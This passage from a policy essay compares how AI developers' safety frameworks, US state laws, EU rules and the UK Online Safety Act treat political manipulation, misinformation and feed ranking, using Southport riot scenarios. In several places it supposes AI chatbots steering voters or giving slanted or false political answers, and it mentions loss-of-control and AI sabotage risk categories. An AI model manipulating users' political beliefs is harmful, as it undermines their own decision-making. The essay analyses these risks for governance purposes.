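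Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or as a matter for its usage rules. Mowshowitz accepted that society must respond to many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI. He also reported that OpenAI's own o3 model recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. However, the old rule may have constrained OpenAI less than it appeared to, because a company can rewrite its own framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary, criticizes even the new version for not specifying how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

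### A partial return

Manipulation reappeared a year later in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI presented the document as a response to California's law and the EU code. California's law does not cover manipulation, so the EU code is the more likely reason for including it.

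OpenAI's new commitment on manipulation is less detailed than its commitments on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The company sets three tiers of capability for each of those three risks and estimates how likely and severe they are. It sets no tiers for manipulation, and its approach there is "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release often works better against manipulation than testing a model beforehand.

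That is reasonable for influence operations, because a single request for a local news article looks harmless, and investigators may recognise the operation only from patterns across many accounts. It is less convincing for ordinary use, because a developer could run the Dutch data protection authority's test of voting advice before a launch.

In its announcement, OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after a new model, Astra, neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks; persuasion was not the reason.

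The revised Model Spec of October 2026 may matter more for ordinary conversations. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, human agency is one of the spec's five values, and models should help users make their own decisions. A chatbot that followed the spec would explain the parties' positions instead of steering an undecided voter, even if nobody was trying to manipulate her. OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. OpenAI's November 2026 overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, refers to "misuse and misalignment" in its heading for publicly released models. A model that obeyed its developer and served honest users could make politics more hostile without fitting either term.

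### Google's threshold and Anthropic's policy

Five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A critical capability level is a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts and additional severe harm can reasonably be expected. Google tests for warning signs before releasing a new frontier model. If the model has reached the level, the company must prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios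 that the tests include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

Google's framework classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors", but its description of the capability does not require a malicious user. A chatbot that could change beliefs on this scale for a propagandist might also do so by accident, and the tests could help detect both risks. The safeguards focus more on deliberate misuse. Google's examples include verifying users, moderating accounts and detecting attempts to get around a model's restrictions, none of which would help if ordinary people were receiving slanted answers. Further safety training, another of its examples, might help in that case.

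OpenAI's criteria can exclude a slow political harm completely, while Google considers speed when it recommends how much protection a model needs. Google recommends only a moderate level of security against theft for a model that reaches its manipulation threshold, partly because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself. It also calls this threshold exploratory. In April 2026, Google added lower thresholds, for significant but less than severe harm, to its rules on weapons of mass destruction and on systems that might undermine human control, but not to its rules on manipulation. A model that could shift opinion slightly among millions of people might therefore never trigger a warning.

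Competition could also weaken the threshold. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider whether a rival's model has the same capability with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. This reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every company follows it, each can release a persuasive model because the others have done so, as with the two competing feeds.

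Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for political manipulation. It mainly covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's separate usage policy bans influence operations and election interference, and the company's investigators remove the accounts of customers who attempt them. Anthropic therefore handles political misuse much as OpenAI did after April 2025.

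### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report critical safety incidents to the state, and to protect employees who raise concerns. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

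None of the three versions of the rumour comes close to qualifying. A riot that did £5 million of damage would be far too small, and the list does not include encouraging a crowd with a false story. Harm that accumulates across separate incidents would not qualify either. If 300 riots did £5 million of damage each, the total would be £1.5 billion, but no single riot would reach the threshold.

Brundage and colleagues describe misuse as "partly covered". In California, this means that weapons and cyberattacks are covered but propaganda is not. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can yet know how it will change companies' behaviour.

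### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk much more broadly than California defines catastrophe. Its definition, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110, an explanatory passage of the Act, mentions democratic processes and the spread of false content. It lists misuse among the conditions that influence a risk, alongside the model's reliability, fairness and security. Under the Act, systemic risk can therefore come from a propagandist misusing a model or from a model giving a faulty answer, whereas Bengio and colleagues use the term for the effects of widespread deployment and treat malicious use separately.

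Academic writers had similar concerns. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 documents, selected from 1,781, and found 13 categories of systemic risk. One category, democracy, covered damage to democratic processes and to public trust in institutions. The researchers recorded which risks the literature discussed without judging whether those risks were plausible.

The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but only risks specific to those models' "high-impact capabilities". A feed that spreads a neighbour's mistake doesn't use such a model, and a much simpler chatbot could have given the false answer in version C. The broad phrase "society as a whole" covers a harm only if the risk is specific to those capabilities.

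Companies can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The experts who drafted it argued over which risks every company should have to assess. The third draft, from March 2025, required companies to assess a short list of risks and left others, including wider risks to democracy and fundamental rights, largely to their judgement. A sample framework by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how a company could follow that draft. The framework lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation as known unacceptable risks.

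Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the draft made legal requirements optional. One argument for the short list is that a developer can design a test for help with a cyberattack more easily than one for damage to democracy. But when a duty is optional, a company has a reason not to look for evidence that would make it act.

The final Code, published in July 2025, is a compromise. Companies that sign it must always assess the four listed risks and follow a process to identify others, in which democratic processes are among the subjects to consider. They must therefore assess manipulation, but they have to assess polarisation only if they first conclude that their model creates a systemic risk of it. This is consistent with Brundage and colleagues' rating of the Code as fully covering misuse and partially covering emergent social phenomena.

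Two other parts of the AI Act treat intent differently. Its ban on certain manipulative AI systems applies when a system's techniques have the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour and the distortion causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if their provider intends them to influence elections or voting, though the duties attached to this classification do not yet apply. A general chatbot that gives bad voting advice could escape the classification because its provider intended it for something else.

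### Effects on civic discourse

The Digital Services Act is better suited to version B. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include actual or foreseeable negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" and on public security.

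The article covers effects whether or not anyone intended them. It requires companies to examine their recommender systems and to check whether fake accounts or automated tools are manipulating the service. The platform in the example would have to consider the planted rumour and the honest mistake in the same assessment. The law would cover the chatbot in version C only if it were part of a large enough service.

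Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing a ranking system. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and approved researchers can request data. The Commission's case against TikTok over Romania's election is based on these duties.

Platforms' assessments can be narrow even when the duty to assess is broad. When platforms published their first reports in late 2024, a coalition of civil society groups found that the reports concentrated on harmful material posted by users and gave too little attention to risks from the platforms' own design. Companies make the first assessment themselves, and they have a reason to favor explanations that blame users. The article also leaves "civic discourse" undefined. One platform could measure hostility between party supporters while another counted the false claims it had removed, and readers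 could not tell from the two reports which platform did more harm.

### Britain after Southport

For adult users, Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers illegal content. Platforms must assess how people could use their services to spread it and how their algorithms affect its spread. They have no similar duty for content that is legal but harmful to adults.

Intent matters under the Act, which made it an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false, with intent to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience. The operator in version A might commit this offence and, if he works for a foreign state, the more serious one of foreign interference. The frightened resident in version B commits neither, because she believes what she posts. The platform therefore has a legal duty to deal with the operator's post but not with hers, even if the ranking system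 gives both the same reach and the crowd does the same damage.

This difference arose in police cases in the summer of 2024. A court jailed a Derby man for three months after he falsely claimed in a TikTok livestream that rioters were chasing him. Police arrested a woman over an early post that repeated the false name for the Southport attacker, but dropped the case because there was not enough evidence.

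In July 2025, the Commons committee that investigated the riots concluded that the Act would have made little difference to the spread of the misleading content even if fully in force. The committee wanted platforms to reduce the reach of claims that fact-checkers had identified as misleading and that could cause significant harm. It also wanted platforms to let users reset what a recommendation system had learned about them, and called for rules on generative AI platforms and on advertising income from viral falsehoods.

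In its reply that October, the government rejected the call for new legislation on generative AI platforms, arguing that the existing Act already covered AI-generated content. It also declined to intervene directly in the advertising market. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called the response complacent and warned that the riots could happen again.

In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms prepare plans for crises and keep potentially illegal posts out of recommended feeds until someone has reviewed them. The second measure would have slowed some of the incitement in 2024. It would not have stopped a false rumour posted in good faith unless the platform had reason to think the post was illegal.

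### Different rules, different remedies

The rules lead to different remedies because different events bring them into play:

| Rule | When it applies to a political harm | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' usage policies | A customer uses a model for banned political purposes | Account bans |
| Google's manipulation threshold | A model could change beliefs on a dangerous scale | Tests, limits on access and a safety case |
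| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Almost never | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | A highly capable model creates a risk of manipulation, or of another systemic harm that the company identifies | Risk assessment and safeguards |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | A very large service has foreseeable effects on civic discourse, elections or public security | Design or ranking changes, audits |
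| Online Safety Act | The content is illegal | Removal, limits on spread, prosecution of the sender |

A ban or a prosecution works only if there is a culprit. Design duties can reduce harm even when there is no culprit, but they would do little against an operator who paid volunteers to copy a rumour into private group chats. A country would need both kinds of rule to address all three versions of the rumour.

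Some evidence suggests that legal duties change what companies do. For example, OpenAI began covering manipulation again in 2026, although so far the change is mostly on paper. In Europe, the Digital Services Act also requires the largest services to offer a content ranking that does not use profiles of their users. Meta and TikTok introduced such options in 2023, when the duty took effect. In October 2025, a few weeks before the Dutch election, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users stay on the non-profiled feed once they had chosen it, because its apps kept returning them to the profiled one.

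In the EU, TikTok also withdrew a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, after the Commission opened proceedings over its possible addictiveness. No attacker was involved, and the regulator brought about the change by using a duty about design.

Such changes may not make politics calmer. Switching to chronological feeds had no measurable calming effect in Guess and colleagues' experiment, and nobody has shown that Article 34 reduced hostility or unrest. That would be difficult to show because the law took effect across the whole EU, leaving no comparable group of European countries without it.

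Companies sometimes respond to regulation by withdrawing a service. In late 2025, Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU, citing new rules on how campaigns target voters and disclose who paid. That removed some misleading advertisements, but small parties that followed the rules also lost a cheap way to reach voters.

### The case for narrow coverage

Many people who worry about free speech would prefer laws to cover little beyond deliberate fraud, threats and foreign interference. Political argument is often angry, and some claims made in it are false. A government that punished honest mistakes would make people afraid to discuss a stabbing until the police had issued a statement, and the police may be slow or wrong.

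Platforms could also remove lawful posts to avoid penalties. Suppose a post earns a platform ten pence, and keeping it carries a 2% chance of a £1,000 penalty. The expected penalty is £20, so the platform removes the post even though it is 98% likely to be lawful. In 2022, British ministers dropped a plan to regulate "legal but harmful" content for adults, partly because of this concern.

In the United States, the constitutional protection of speech limits what legislators can do. The Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choices about which posts to display are often protected speech. It did not settle how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, which might include some engagement-based ranking. Laws against deliberate deception can also fail. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a Californian law against deceptive election deepfakes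 that applied only to people who acted with malice.

Another difficulty is that the evidence of harm is weak. The measured effects of feeds on hostility between parties are modest at most, and no experiment has connected a ranking rule to a riot. Legislators could impose large burdens to prevent a very small effect, or make matters worse by banning the wrong kind of ranking. The evidence that deliberate operations have an impact is also weak, but banning fake accounts burdens honest users much less than restricting how they argue.

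Broad powers are also open to abuse. Since 2022 Russia has imprisoned people for spreading "false information" about its army. In a milder case in August 2024, Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, wrote to Elon Musk before Musk's live interview with Donald Trump. Breton reminded him of X's duties under the Digital Services Act and mentioned the unrest in Britain. The Commission said that it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. Breton may have been worried about incitement, but he had influence over enforcement and was writing about an interview with a candidate in another country that had not yet taken place.

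Supporters of wider coverage reply that a law can require a company to study a harm without banning anyone's speech. The example of the removed post applies most strongly to penalties for individual posts. Article 34 concerns a company's systems, so one false rumour would not normally lead to a fine. A regulator can also require changes that apply whatever opinions users express, such as a limit on how many invitations one account may send. Facebook introduced such a limit after it saw real people build harmful networks.

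But a rule that ignores opinions can still affect one side more. Suppose 20% of posts by one party's supporters and 10% of posts by its rival's supporters are hostile, and each post normally has the same reach. If a law made platforms halve the reach of hostile posts, the first group would lose 10% of its total reach and the second 5%. The first party would probably call this censorship. The gap would not prove bias, since the first party's supporters wrote more hostile posts, but whether the rule was fair would depend on who defined hostility and whether others could check the definition.

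Weak evidence that ranking contributes to unrest is a better reason to reject strong remedies than to reject measurement. Platforms hold most of the data that could settle the question, and they have little reason to release it unless they have a duty to assess the risk. A law could require large platforms to test each major ranking change on a small random group of users before launch and to let independent researchers examine the results. Under such a law, the resident who misheard the conversation could still have posted her warning, and if the trial in version B had shown that false rumours travelled further under the new rule, the managers would have had to explain their decision before the riot.
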